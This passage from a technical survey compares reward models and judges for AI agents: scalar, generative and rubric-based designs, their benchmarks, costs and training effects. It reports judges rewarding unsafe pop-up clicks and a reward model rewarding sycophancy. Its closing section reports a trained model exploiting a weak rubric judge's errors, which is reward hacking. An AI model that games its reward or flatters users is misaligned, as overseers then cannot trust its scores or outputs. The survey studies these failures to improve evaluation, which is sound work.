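The gains are small but consistent. Random rewards of the same size didn't help, so the judgments must contain useful information. The method added about 20% to training time for the smaller model, but 270 steps with it still beat 400 steps without it. Each evaluation was repeated three times, but the reported variation doesn't cover differences between training runs. Stronger agents might benefit less, since they fail less often.

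The results are better evidence about the value of comparisons than about Bradley–Terry, because none of the ablations replaced the formula with a simpler rule, such as counting wins. The agent's own model made the judgments, which agreed only moderately with a stronger model's (an F1 score of about 0.6 to 0.7, where guessing would give about 0.5). The method made agents better at passing tests, but no people took part, so it wasn't tested on what users want.

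### Matching the test to the use

A developer who wants to choose the best of several candidate steps needs the right order near the top of the list, within one situation. Accuracy on random pairs is a poor test of this, because most random pairs don't include the best candidates. A better test is to have raters compare the top-scoring step with the runner-up and a few others in new situations. If they often prefer one of the alternatives, the order near the top is wrong. Distinguishing a 60% preference from an even split takes about 200 independent judgments.

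A ranking of agents has to stay stable when the mix of comparisons changes. The developer can refit the scores with every pair weighted equally, run the dropped-votes check, and report a tie wherever the order changes easily. If the developer also has a direct measure of success, such as the share of tasks completed, they should compare the two rankings and find out why they differ.

Training needs the distances between scores to be meaningful and to stay meaningful as the agent changes. One easy test is to score existing runs from two versions of the agent, then compare their average scores before and after shrinking the gaps between the highest scores. If this changes which version has the higher average, the result depends on distances that the comparisons may not justify. During training, raters should also regularly compare new runs with runs from an earlier version. If the average score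 rises but raters don't prefer the new runs, the developer should stop training and collect comparisons of the agent's current behaviour.

Adding step scores over a run requires the scores to have the same zero point and unit in every situation. Comparisons within single situations can't test this, but the developer can add up the step scores for pairs of complete runs and check whether the totals predict which run raters prefer, especially when the runs differ in length or pass through different situations.

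If the totals fail this test, comparing steps from different situations might help set the zero points. Sun and colleagues found that comparing responses to different prompts improved their reward models, particularly when responses to the same prompt were very similar. But their simulated raters used true scores. A person may not be able to say whether reading a file during one task is better than asking a question during another, so scoring complete runs is usually safer.

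## Scalar and generative reward models compared on agent runs

Studies that compare scalar and generative reward models usually change several things at once. Many generative models, for example, both write an assessment and read two runs side by side, so the cause of a difference in accuracy is often unclear.

### Three separate choices

Anyone who builds a reward model has to choose what it reads, what it produces and how it learns. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, compare five combinations, the last of which is their own:

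| Model | Reads | Produces | Learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | One response | A number | Bradley–Terry loss |
| GRAM | Two responses | A verdict | Predicting the rater's choice |
| Pairwise GRPO | Two responses | An assessment and a verdict | A reward for each correct verdict |
| Pointwise GRPO | One response | An assessment and a score | A reward when the preferred response scores higher |
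| Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO) | One response | An assessment and a probability | Bradley–Terry likelihood |

GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method that samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

A model that scores one run at a time puts every run on a single scale, however much it writes before giving the score. A model that reads two runs together can give each pair its own probability, so it could reproduce the rater who ignores small differences in risk and ends up with circular preferences. But its verdicts need not be consistent, and as earlier sections showed, such judges can produce cycles or change their verdict when the order of the runs changes.

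### A written assessment with a Bradley–Terry likelihood

BTPO has a language model write an assessment of one response and then answer the question "Is this response good?" Let $q_A$ be the probability that it answers "yes" for response A, averaged over all the assessments it might write. Then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{q_A}{q_A+q_B}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\log q$ as the score. An average over every possible assessment can't be computed, and a single sampled assessment gives a poor estimate of the average, so Feng and colleagues sample four assessments per response during training.

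Suppose the four assessments of reading the code (A) lead to "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, which average 0.7, and those of editing it (B) average 0.3. The model predicts that raters prefer A 70% of the time. If a rater prefers A, training adjusts the model with a strength of 0.3, one minus the predicted chance, as it would a scalar model. The assessments of A share this adjustment in proportion to their probabilities, so the one that led to 0.9 gets 32% of it and the one that led to 0.4 gets 14%. Over time, the model learns to write assessments that lead to the rater's choice.

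Feng and colleagues trained the models on the same comparisons, starting from the same base models. The table shows how often some of the trained models picked the preferred response.

| Base model and method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, scalar | 69.2% | 58.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, BTPO | 70.5% | 61.4% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pairwise GRPO | 64.7% | 52.2% | 53.7% |
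| Qwen2.5 7B, BTPO | 70.4% | 61.4% | 85.4% |

Across the base models, the GRPO versions wrote assessments but still did substantially worse than the plain scalar model, which wrote none. GRAM, which reads both responses but writes no assessment, sometimes beat the scalar model on helpfulness and harmlessness but lost on the other two tasks. BTPO beat them all. Its lead over the scalar model in the first column could be noise, since the test had only 1,000 pairs, but its lead on maths is more convincing.

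The loss seems to explain much of this. When Feng and colleagues weighted every comparison equally, instead of giving more weight to those the model got wrong, the 3B BTPO model's accuracy fell from 82% to 62% on maths and from 71% to 59% on helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Other matched comparisons

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, got a different result with the same small Llama model. They trained a scalar and a generative model on the same preferences, and the generative model was clearly better at picking the preferred response on two benchmarks. But their data included explanations written by people, which only the generative model could learn from, while Feng and colleagues gave their models no example assessments. Generative models may therefore need good examples, although RM-R1, a published generative model that had such examples, also did poorly on Feng and colleagues'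 tasks.

*Robometer* (2026) compares two ways of learning from pairs of robot videos. One scores each video separately and uses the Bradley–Terry loss. The other reads both videos together and predicts which is better. The rank correlation between the model's ordering of runs and the correct one was 0.325 with the first method and 0.655 with the second. Neither method writes an assessment, which suggests that reading both runs together can help even without written reasoning, although the two methods also used different losses.

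A scalar reward model can match a much larger general language model at picking preferred responses. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on diverse preferences in four domains. A scalar model with 8 billion parameters picked the preferred response 69.97% of the time, compared with 69.77% for a general language model with 235 billion. The scalar model also ranked responses far more consistently, with a score of 58% against 16%.

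Apart from the robot videos, none of these comparisons used agents' runs.

### Plan-RewardBench

The most direct comparison on runs with tools is Plan-RewardBench, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built from 1,171 pairs of runs in four families:

- **Safety refusal** (51 pairs): the user asks for something harmful, sometimes after many harmless requests.
- **Tool irrelevance or unavailability** (275 pairs): no available tool helps, so the agent should answer directly or admit that it can't do the task.
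- **Complex planning** (484 pairs): the task has several parts, and the user may change the requirements along the way.
- **Error recovery** (361 pairs): a tool fails or returns nothing, and the agent has to find out why.

The researchers had several language models attempt each task. About 70% of the runs are unaltered attempts, and the rest contain planted faults, such as a wrong budget or a failed call that the agent repeats unchanged. They made near misses by changing only the agent's text in a strong run, not the tool calls or results.

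Three model judges scored every run from 1 to 5 against written criteria for its family, and the run's final score was the median. Large disagreements and ties went to a further review, and the researchers discarded cases that remained unclear. They then paired a high-scoring run with a lower-scoring one of similar length and kept the pair only if another judge, reading both runs together, agreed with the label.

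Two people also judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86 for safety refusal, 0.81 for tool irrelevance, 0.75 for error recovery and 0.71 for planning. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}}$$

If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.71 means that the two people agreed on about 86% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.86 means about 93%. Neither figure measures how often people agreed with the labels from the language models.

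The scalar models scored each run separately. The generative models and general judges read both runs, once in each order. The table gives the accuracy of some of the 21 models tested. The average covers seven categories, four of them for planning.

| Model | Kind | Safety refusal | Tool irrelevance | Error recovery | Hard multi-turn planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | General judge | 55.9% | 63.7% | 73.8% | 68.8% | 69.96% |
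| INF-ORM 70B | Scalar | 58.5% | 66.9% | 69.8% | 65.0% | 69.21% |
| GPT-5 | General judge | 84.8% | 69.7% | 69.4% | 45.8% | 68.54% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Scalar | 56.9% | 65.5% | 75.4% | 61.4% | 66.46% |
| RRM 32B | Trained generative | 60.3% | 61.2% | 67.2% | 62.1% | 66.45% |

The best general judge and the best scalar model are effectively tied, because chance alone would shift each average by roughly 1.7 points. The three trained generative models averaged 65% to 66%, no better than scalar models a quarter of their size.

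On safety refusals, all six scalar models scored between 49% and 59%, which is indistinguishable from guessing on 51 pairs, while GPT-5 reached 84.8%. But the judge with the best average did no better than the scalar models on these pairs, and another general judge got only 41%. In error recovery, the 8B scalar model scored highest of all the models. Wang, Hu and colleagues suggest that scalar models can detect explicit signals, such as error messages in the log, but have more trouble with faults that require following a plan.

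Several things besides the models' design could explain these results. The models differ in size and training data, though size alone doesn't explain them, since a 27B scalar model averaged only 53%. The labels also come from language models that applied written criteria. A general judge can follow criteria in its prompt, but a scalar model must have learned them in training. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 served as labelling judges, and models from the same two families led on tool irrelevance and safety refusal. Qwen-Plus judged some runs that it had produced itself.

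The judges often wrongly favoured runs that made unnecessary tool calls, retried a failed call without changing anything, or completed the original plan after the user had changed the request. A coding agent trained on these verdicts could learn to run pointless searches before every answer.

### Long runs

Wang, Hu and colleagues report that accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several models did worse than chance. Accuracy fell most steeply for the judges that read two runs together and more gradually for the scalar models.

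However, the longest single run in the benchmark has 29,622 tokens. Only two runs joined together can exceed 32,000, so the scalar models, which read one run at a time, never had to read anything that long. The average run has only a few thousand tokens, so very few pairs can have exceeded 32,000 either. When length is measured in turns, the judges did better on long runs. On those with more than 30 turns, they averaged 65.8% and the scalar models 52.0%, the widest gap at any length. Judges may well have trouble reading two very long logs at once, but this benchmark doesn't establish that scalar models handle long runs better.

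A judge could also search a long log for the parts that matter. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested this on recordings of people using desktop software, with a median of 121 steps per recording. People wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. The researchers then swapped the instructions, so that a competent recording became a failure. In one case, the instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon, then coloured and exported it correctly.

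Each judge saw one recording and decided whether the agent had fulfilled the instruction. The table shows each judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, for the 528 hardest cases.

| Judge | Reads the whole log at once | Searches the log with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |
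| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% |

Tools helped GPT-5.5 and hurt the two smaller open models. Part of the difference may come from how the screenshots were presented. When the models read the whole log, the screenshots were merged in groups of four for Qwen and Gemini but not for GPT-5.5.

Judges with similar totals also made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-5.5 with tools caught 90% of the failures but accepted only 72% of the successes, while Qwen without tools caught only 62% of the failures but accepted 94% of the successes. A developer using a judge to select examples for an agent to imitate would probably prefer the stricter GPT-5.5, because wrongly rejecting a good run only leaves it unused.

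### Checking the result as well as the log

A log may not show whether the agent's work is correct, however carefully a judge reads it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a group of language models to inspect the files and programs that the agent left behind. One model works out what the task requires without seeing the agent's account, so the agent can't persuade it that passing a few easy tests is enough. Others propose checks, run them and review the results. If the only evidence comes from the log, the system withholds a verdict.

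This checking system and a judge that compares logs in pairs used the same language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each chose among five attempts at each command-line task from Terminal-Bench 2.1. In the 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, the checking system got credit for 30 and the log judge for 24. However, the checking system's score may be inflated because it leaves ties unbroken, and a task counted as solved if any attempt tied for first was successful.

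The log judge came from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which reports that finer scores, repeated judgments and separate criteria all improve the choice among long runs. But 139 of the judge's 180 scores in this test were between 0.45 and 0.55, so small errors could easily change which run won.

### Judging single steps

Agents that choose between candidate steps need a judge of individual steps, which are harder to judge than whole runs. *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,136 pairs of steps from tasks such as web browsing, travel planning and driving, and tests perception, planning and safety. Among the general models that read images and text, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best at picking the better step, with an average accuracy of 61.6%. The researchers had used three smaller models to select mainly pairs of medium difficulty.

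On safety, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than guessing, choosing the safe step 39% and 22% of the time. In the web tasks, where pop-ups were designed to trick the agent into clicking them, Claude preferred the unsafe step in 85% of cases. It scored 71% on planning, so a judge can be good at planning and still reward dangerous steps. Both models date from 2024 and the study included no scalar models, so it is weak evidence on whether scalar or generative models are better.

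For *CUARewardBench*, the Youtu-Agent Team (2025) had people label 272 runs on a computer desktop as successes or failures and 346 steps as good or bad. A step is good if it raises the chance of success, so the label is much like the change in expected return discussed earlier. The team chose good steps that weren't obvious and bad steps that looked reasonable. The best single judge was correct on 82% of runs but only 68% of steps.

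When its prompt included the rest of the run, the same judge identified 68% of bad steps, up from 45% when it was given only the run so far, but it recognised only 66% of good steps, down from 89%. The two prompts also asked for different kinds of analysis, so the later events may not fully explain the change. Developers who want to train agents to make good decisions rather than lucky ones should still check how much a judge relies on hindsight.

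Combining judges produced fewer verdicts but made them more reliable. The Youtu-Agent Team collected three verdicts from two models and accepted only unanimous ones. This gave a verdict on about two thirds of the runs, and 92% of those verdicts were correct. For individual steps, the verdicts were unanimous less than half the time, and 83% of the unanimous ones were correct.

### Running costs

Reading runs in pairs usually costs more than writing assessments. Suppose a developer wants to rank eight runs of 5,000 tokens each, and every assessment takes 500 tokens:

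| Method | Judgments | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 8 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Generative model, one run at a time | 8 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Generative model, each run against two reference runs | 16 | 160,000 | 8,000 |
| Generative model, every pair in both orders | 56 | 560,000 | 28,000 |

Tokens a model writes typically cost several times as much as tokens it reads, but comparing every pair is still by far the most expensive method. Wu and colleagues reduce the 28 pairs among eight coding attempts to 20 by using rounds like those of a Swiss chess tournament. With six attempts, their schedule does not reduce the number of comparisons. If the developer only needs the best of eight runs, a knockout takes seven comparisons, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best run.

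Judging runs with a scalar model can leave more compute for extra attempts. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) finds that methods built on scalar-style models match or beat generative ones at practical compute budgets, because generative judges use so much of the compute to write out long reasoning. A generative judge makes more sense when mistakes are serious and there are few runs to judge.

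### Whether better judges produced better agents

When judges only have to choose among finished runs, more accurate ones have generally led to better results. Wang, Hu and colleagues had a function-calling agent attempt each task four times and let different models pick one attempt. Always taking the first attempt scored 48.7% on a separate benchmark, and a perfect choice would have scored 61.5%. Qwen-Plus reached 55.1%, RRM 32B 52.4% and the 8B Skywork model 52.1%. RRM is generative and Skywork is scalar, but their accuracy on Plan-RewardBench is almost identical, so accuracy seems to have mattered more here than design.

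Men and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between a judge's accuracy on their benchmark and an agent's success when that judge guided its search through websites. This figure comes from only five judges and 100 tasks, so the true relationship could be much weaker.

*SWE-World* (2026) reports the largest gain from a generative model on coding runs. Its 32B model predicts a test report before it gives a verdict. Choosing among eight attempts with this model raised the share of software issues solved from 55.0% to 68.2%. An earlier 32B model that only produces a score reached 59.6%. The two models had different training data, so the test report may explain only part of the difference.

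Training an agent is a harder test of the judge, because the agent changes in response to it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that their generative model's advantage largely disappeared when they used it to train a chatbot. As the reward, they used the model's probability that each response beats a reference response. Once the model has written an assessment that favours one response, that probability is usually close to 0 or 1, so it doesn't show how much better the response is.

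Rewarding each response for the number of other responses it beats worked better, raising the score on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8% to 41.3%. But counting wins puts the responses back on a single scale, in the same order as a Bradley–Terry fit. When verdicts form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method also overturns the least supported ones. Reading two responses at once helped the model judge each pair, but the training still needed one number per response.

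In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of five sizes and tested them on creative writing. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed test pairs at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, training with the verdict-only judges produced better writers, according to a larger reference judge. With 4B models, the writer trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the other writer peaked at 961.

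Like the judges it favoured, the reference judge gave verdicts without reasoning and had the same kind of training, so it may have shared their blind spots. A smaller follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive. The study is strong evidence that accuracy on a fixed test doesn't guarantee a good training signal, but weaker evidence that reasoning itself does harm.

For coding agents, *SWE-RM* (2025) argues that picking the best of several runs is too narrow a test of a reward model. Training an agent also requires the reward model to separate good runs from bad ones throughout the range, and to be calibrated, so that about 70% of the runs it rates at 70% succeed. An agent trained with a reward model built for these aims solved a share of issues three percentage points higher than an agent trained on test results.

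### A matched test on agent runs

A developer choosing between these designs can run the comparison that is missing from the literature. The developer would train at least three versions from the same base model, on the same human comparisons of the agent's own runs: a scalar model, a model that reads one run and writes an assessment, and a model that reads two runs. Training the first two with the Bradley–Terry likelihood would isolate the effect of writing an assessment. A version that reads two runs and gives only a verdict would help isolate the effect of reading both.

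Small differences in accuracy take many pairs to detect. If exactly one of two reward models is right on 30% of pairs, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference requires about 940 pairs. A comparison should report results by type of task and by the length of a single run, so that a pair stays in the same length group whether a model reads its runs separately or together.

The choice of test pairs matters too. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten scalar models on the pairs of chatbot responses about which they disagreed most. The 8B Skywork model that led on error recovery in Plan-RewardBench came seventh. Testing candidate models on pairs where they disagree is an efficient way to find out where they differ, but estimating how accurate each one will be in use still requires a random sample.

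## Rubric-based reward models

The judges that labelled Plan-RewardBench scored runs against written criteria. A rubric-based reward model works in much the same way:

1. A person or a language model writes criteria for the task and usually gives each one a weight.
2. A model judge checks the run against each criterion.
3. A formula combines the answers into a reward.

Let $a_i$ be 1 if the run meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_i$ be the criterion's weight. The usual formula is a weighted average:

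$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

### How speed can make up for a broken budget

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel for at most €1,200, then lowers the limit to €900 while the agent is searching. In one run, the agent finishes quickly but spends €1,150. In another, it takes longer and asks a question the user has already answered, but spends €880.

| Criterion | Weight | Quick run | Slow run |
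|---|---|---|---|
| The dates and the city are right | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| The total is within the user's latest budget | 3 | No | Yes |
| The run takes at most ten steps | 2 | Yes | No |
| The agent asks nothing the user has already answered | 2 | Yes | No |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.7** | **0.6** |

The quick run wins because the last two criteria both reward speed and together outweigh the budget, though neither does alone. The weighted average puts the two runs back on one scale, with a trade-off between money and time that nobody chose deliberately. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same problem in training, where a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones.

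A budget weight above 4 would reverse this result. But to guarantee that a run over budget never beats one within budget, the weight must exceed 7, the sum of the other weights, and it must rise whenever someone adds a criterion.

A veto is simpler. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle banking tasks, multiplies the weighted average by a gate $G$, which is 1 if the run meets every mandatory criterion and 0 otherwise. If staying within budget is mandatory, the quick run scores 0 and the slow run still scores 0.6. The veto also gives each run a single number, so it can't represent circular preferences, but it stops speed from making up for a budget violation.

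Vetoes have their own drawbacks. A run that is €5 over budget scores the same as one that is €5,000 over, and if every attempt breaks the rule, training has nothing to reinforce. False alarms also do more damage. If a rubric has four mandatory criteria and the judge independently fails a good run on each of them 5% of the time, then 19% of good runs score zero.

Mandatory criteria therefore need reliable checks. In *Bank-World*, a criterion fails if the program's check fails, whatever the model judge concludes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which deals with questions about images, the model that writes a rubric also confirms that a known correct answer meets all the essential criteria.

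A middle way, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls conjunctive grouping, is to count several criteria as one item and give a run credit for it only if the run meets all of them. If the dates and the budget form one item worth 6 points, the quick run scores 0.4 and the slow run 0.6.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that a plain sum also ignores dependencies between criteria. An agent could earn points for explaining a hotel's cancellation terms even if the hotel is in the wrong city.

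Yes-or-no answers cause many ties. A judge can instead give each criterion a score between 0 and 1, but *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) warns that criteria with equal weights may then affect the total unequally. Suppose a judge scores clear successes and failures at 0.9 and 0.1 on one criterion, but at 0.6 and 0.4 on another. The first criterion then moves the total four times as much as the second, even if the judge is right every time.

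### Learning criteria from preference pairs

Writing criteria by hand for every task is slow, and language models tend to write too many. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that most examples in an existing set of rubrics had at least seven criteria. Removing up to three criteria at random changed a reward model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Their own method starts from pairs of responses with a known preference. A large language model lists the strengths and faults of each response and quotes the passage that supports each point. It then writes a few criteria that explain the preference. The researchers keep these criteria only if a judge that applies them picks the preferred response. They used 3,000 examples to train a smaller model to write criteria, and another 3,000 to train a judge to apply them.

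The table shows how often different models picked the better of two chatbot responses on three benchmarks.

| Model | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDRRM 14B | Rubric | 92.8% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 88.3% |
| CDRRM 8B | Rubric | 92.0% | 85.8% | 83.2% | 87.0% |
| RM-R1 32B | Rubric | 91.4% | 79.1% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| INF-ORM 70B | Scalar | 95.1% | 70.9% | 78.3% | 81.4% |
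| Skywork 8B | Scalar | 92.5% | 70.1% | 77.0% | 79.9% |

The 5.7% gain over RM-R1 that Liu and colleagues report is relative, and equals 4.8 percentage points. Scalar models still do best on RewardBench. Most of CDRRM's lead over them comes from RM-Bench, whose hardest part tests whether length and formatting mislead a model. On that part, CDRRM 14B scored 83.4% and the scalar model INF-ORM scored 44.8%.

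The five scalar baselines were not all trained the same way. Skywork's model learned from pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss. ArmoRM predicts ratings for several qualities and uses the Bradley–Terry loss only to learn how to weight them, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). The clearest comparison with a scalar Bradley–Terry model is therefore between Skywork's 8B model and the 8B version of CDRRM, which leads by about seven points. But the two have different base models and training data, and CDRRM uses one 8B model to write the criteria and another to judge.

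A test with a single base model is more informative. An 8B judge averaged 76.4% without criteria, 79.0% with criteria written in one step, and 85.8% with CDRRM's criteria, so how the criteria are written seems to matter more than whether the judge has any.

CDRRM writes its criteria after reading both responses, so the criteria can differ from pair to pair. It might compare runs A and B on cost, B and C on speed, and C and A on politeness, which could easily produce a cycle. It also can't score a run without another run to compare it to.

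Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, avoid this by writing criteria from the task alone and scoring each response separately. To reduce ties, they replace each yes or no with the probability that the judge answers "true" minus the probability that it answers "false". After a short introduction to the task with labels from GPT-5-mini, two models learn from preference pairs in turns:

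- The judge earns a reward when its score for the preferred response is higher than its average score for the other one.
- The model that writes the criteria earns a reward when they lead the judge to rank the preferred response higher. It loses some of this reward if the criteria are long or repetitive.

Training uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't need the Bradley–Terry curve. The resulting 8B model averaged 73.1% on ten sets of test pairs, compared with 69.3% before the training in turns and 70.1% for Rubric-RM, an earlier rubric-based model. On one benchmark, the finer scores settled 98 of 140 ties correctly and preserved 305 of 312 verdicts that were already right.

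None of the baselines in that accuracy test was a scalar model. Jiang and colleagues did compare Rubric-ARROW with Skywork's scalar model at picking the best of several responses to 100 prompts. Beyond eight candidates, Skywork's picks got worse, while Rubric-ARROW's stayed close to the best available. The researchers also used both kinds of reward model to train a 7B chatbot:

| Reward model | Following instructions (IFEval) | Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval |
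|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 41.0 |
| Skywork (scalar, Bradley–Terry) | 76.0 | 47.9 |
| ArmoRM (several ratings combined) | 76.0 | 43.2 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 80.7 | 50.7 |

The figures for the two scalar models come from earlier papers, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. When the researchers trained the chatbot with reinforcement learning instead, Rubric-ARROW led Skywork by less, 65.4 to 63.0 on a combined score.

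A closely related model, Rubric-ARM, also writes criteria from the task alone, but its judge reads both responses before choosing. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) reports an average of 74.8% for Rubric-ARM on the same ten test sets, with the same base model. Scoring responses separately may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

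### Checklists for an agent's next step

An agent can't book eight flights and keep the best one. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to argue that web agents need a reward model that judges each step before the agent takes it.

Web-Shepherd first turns the user's request into a checklist of subgoals. For each proposed step, it writes an assessment and then estimates the probability that each subgoal is complete or in progress. The score is

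$$r=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(P_l(\text{complete})+0.5\,P_l(\text{in progress})\Big)$$

where $L$ is the number of subgoals. Suppose the travel agent has four subgoals and proposes to set a price filter. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for the first subgoal, 0.2 and 0.7 for the second, and zero for the others, the step scores (0.95 + 0.55)/4, or about 0.38.

The training data contain about 40,000 pairs of steps. In each pair, the preferred step comes from a human expert's run and the rejected one from a language model. Rules filtered out rejected steps that would also have worked, but some probably remain. The labels reflect what an expert did, which may differ from what a user would have wanted.

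Kim and colleagues tested Web-Shepherd on 165 web tasks. At each step, the agent proposed five actions and carried out the one with the highest score.

| How the agent chose its steps | GPT-4o-mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge, with a checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 34.6% | 39.4% |

For the weaker agent, that is an increase from 39 solved tasks to 57. An untrained judge with a checklist barely helped one agent and hurt the other, so the checklist alone doesn't explain the increase. But without a checklist, the untrained judge lowered the weaker agent's success rate to 15.8%. These agents are old, and stronger ones may propose fewer bad steps.

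The researchers also trained a 3B version with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same data. It did worse than the standard version, especially on websites absent from the training data, and seemed to make little use of the checklist. This is weak evidence against the Bradley–Terry formula, because the standard version also learned to write assessments, and accuracy fell when the researchers removed them. Feng and colleagues' experiments showed that a model can write assessments and still learn from a Bradley–Terry likelihood.

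Web-Shepherd's mistakes included giving a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information, and generating subgoals such as using a filter that the website didn't have. Its score also counts progress from earlier steps, so it suits comparing actions in one situation, but summing it over a run would count the same progress repeatedly.

In *CM2* (2026), which covers conversations with several tool calls, a step can earn credit for a rubric item only if the agent has already met that item's prerequisites and hasn't yet met the item itself. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) writes criteria for each software issue, including which files matter, what kind of edit to expect, and whether the agent keeps repeating useless checks. *ARCO* (2026) trains the agent together with the model that writes and scores criteria for each step.

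*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends scoring the quality of an agent's work separately from the result. If a booking site blocks the agent, the agent may do everything right and still leave the user without a reservation. With a single score, the agent would either lose points for the website's block or get credit for a task it didn't complete.

### Fitting the weights to people's choices

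A developer can write the criteria and let preference data set the weights. If the travel agent's score is a weighted sum of its four criteria and choices follow Bradley–Terry, the log-odds that raters prefer the slow run are

$$\beta_{\text{budget}}-\beta_{\text{steps}}-\beta_{\text{questions}}$$

where each $\beta$ is the learned weight of a criterion. If 90% of raters prefer the slow run, this equals 2.2. More comparisons of the same kind won't separate the three weights, so the developer also needs pairs that differ in only some of the criteria. And if raters never accept a run over budget, whatever else it offers, the best-fitting weight for the budget is infinite. That is a sign that the budget should be a veto.

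Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, fit weights this way on a much larger scale. They had a language model turn Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its AI system should behave, into 329 criteria, and used the 89 most relevant to their experiments. Each of three open models scored candidate responses on these criteria and ranked the responses by how well they followed the constitution. The researchers then used a Plackett–Luce model to estimate the weights from the rankings.

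One advantage is that mistakes are visible in the weights. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet for one model, Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. The researchers replaced it with a penalty. After training, the model's ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for kinds of text absent from training. An ordinary scalar reward model could contain the same mistake, but no single number would reveal it.

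Criteria also limit what a reward model can learn from bad labels. When Gaebler and colleagues added gender stereotypes to preference data on job recommendations, ordinary neural reward models passed the bias on to the models trained on them, while rubric-based ones largely did not. Their rubric measured whether advice changed with a person's gender, but not in which direction. For the same reason, a rubric would not learn a legitimate preference that no criterion describes.

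Language models produced the rankings in this study, scored the criteria, and were then trained on the results. The researchers trained each model on the best responses from a fixed set, so the study doesn't show whether a model that kept generating new responses would find loopholes.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in one network. One output gives a single score and is trained on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Another predicts ratings for general qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, which are the same for every task, unlike the criteria in most rubrics. Training minimises the sum of both losses, so each output benefits from the other's data.

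The 7B model effectively tied with a 70B baseline on RewardBench, scoring 89.0 to the baseline's 88.8. The baseline also predicted several ratings, so it wasn't a scalar Bradley–Terry model either. Both models trained on the same 20,000 rated responses, but the 7B model also trained on 40,000 preference pairs.

Comparisons with the same base model are more convincing. Adding the preference pairs raised the accuracy of the 7B model's ratings output from 66.0 to 79.9. Adding the ratings raised the accuracy of a 2B model's Bradley–Terry output from 64.2 to 71.0. The combined model was also harder to exploit. When the researchers used each model to choose the best of an increasing number of responses, quality as judged by a larger reward model kept rising with the combined model but fell with the 2B Bradley–Terry model alone.

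### How models exploit rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), provides the best evidence on how rubrics fail. They trained a 7B language model to answer medical and science questions, using a judge's rubric-based verdicts as the reward, and had three stronger models recheck those verdicts. The study involved written answers, but agents can exploit the same weaknesses.

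With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the model increasingly learned to exploit the judge's errors. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% at first to 65% by the end of training. In science, it rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

The judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size:

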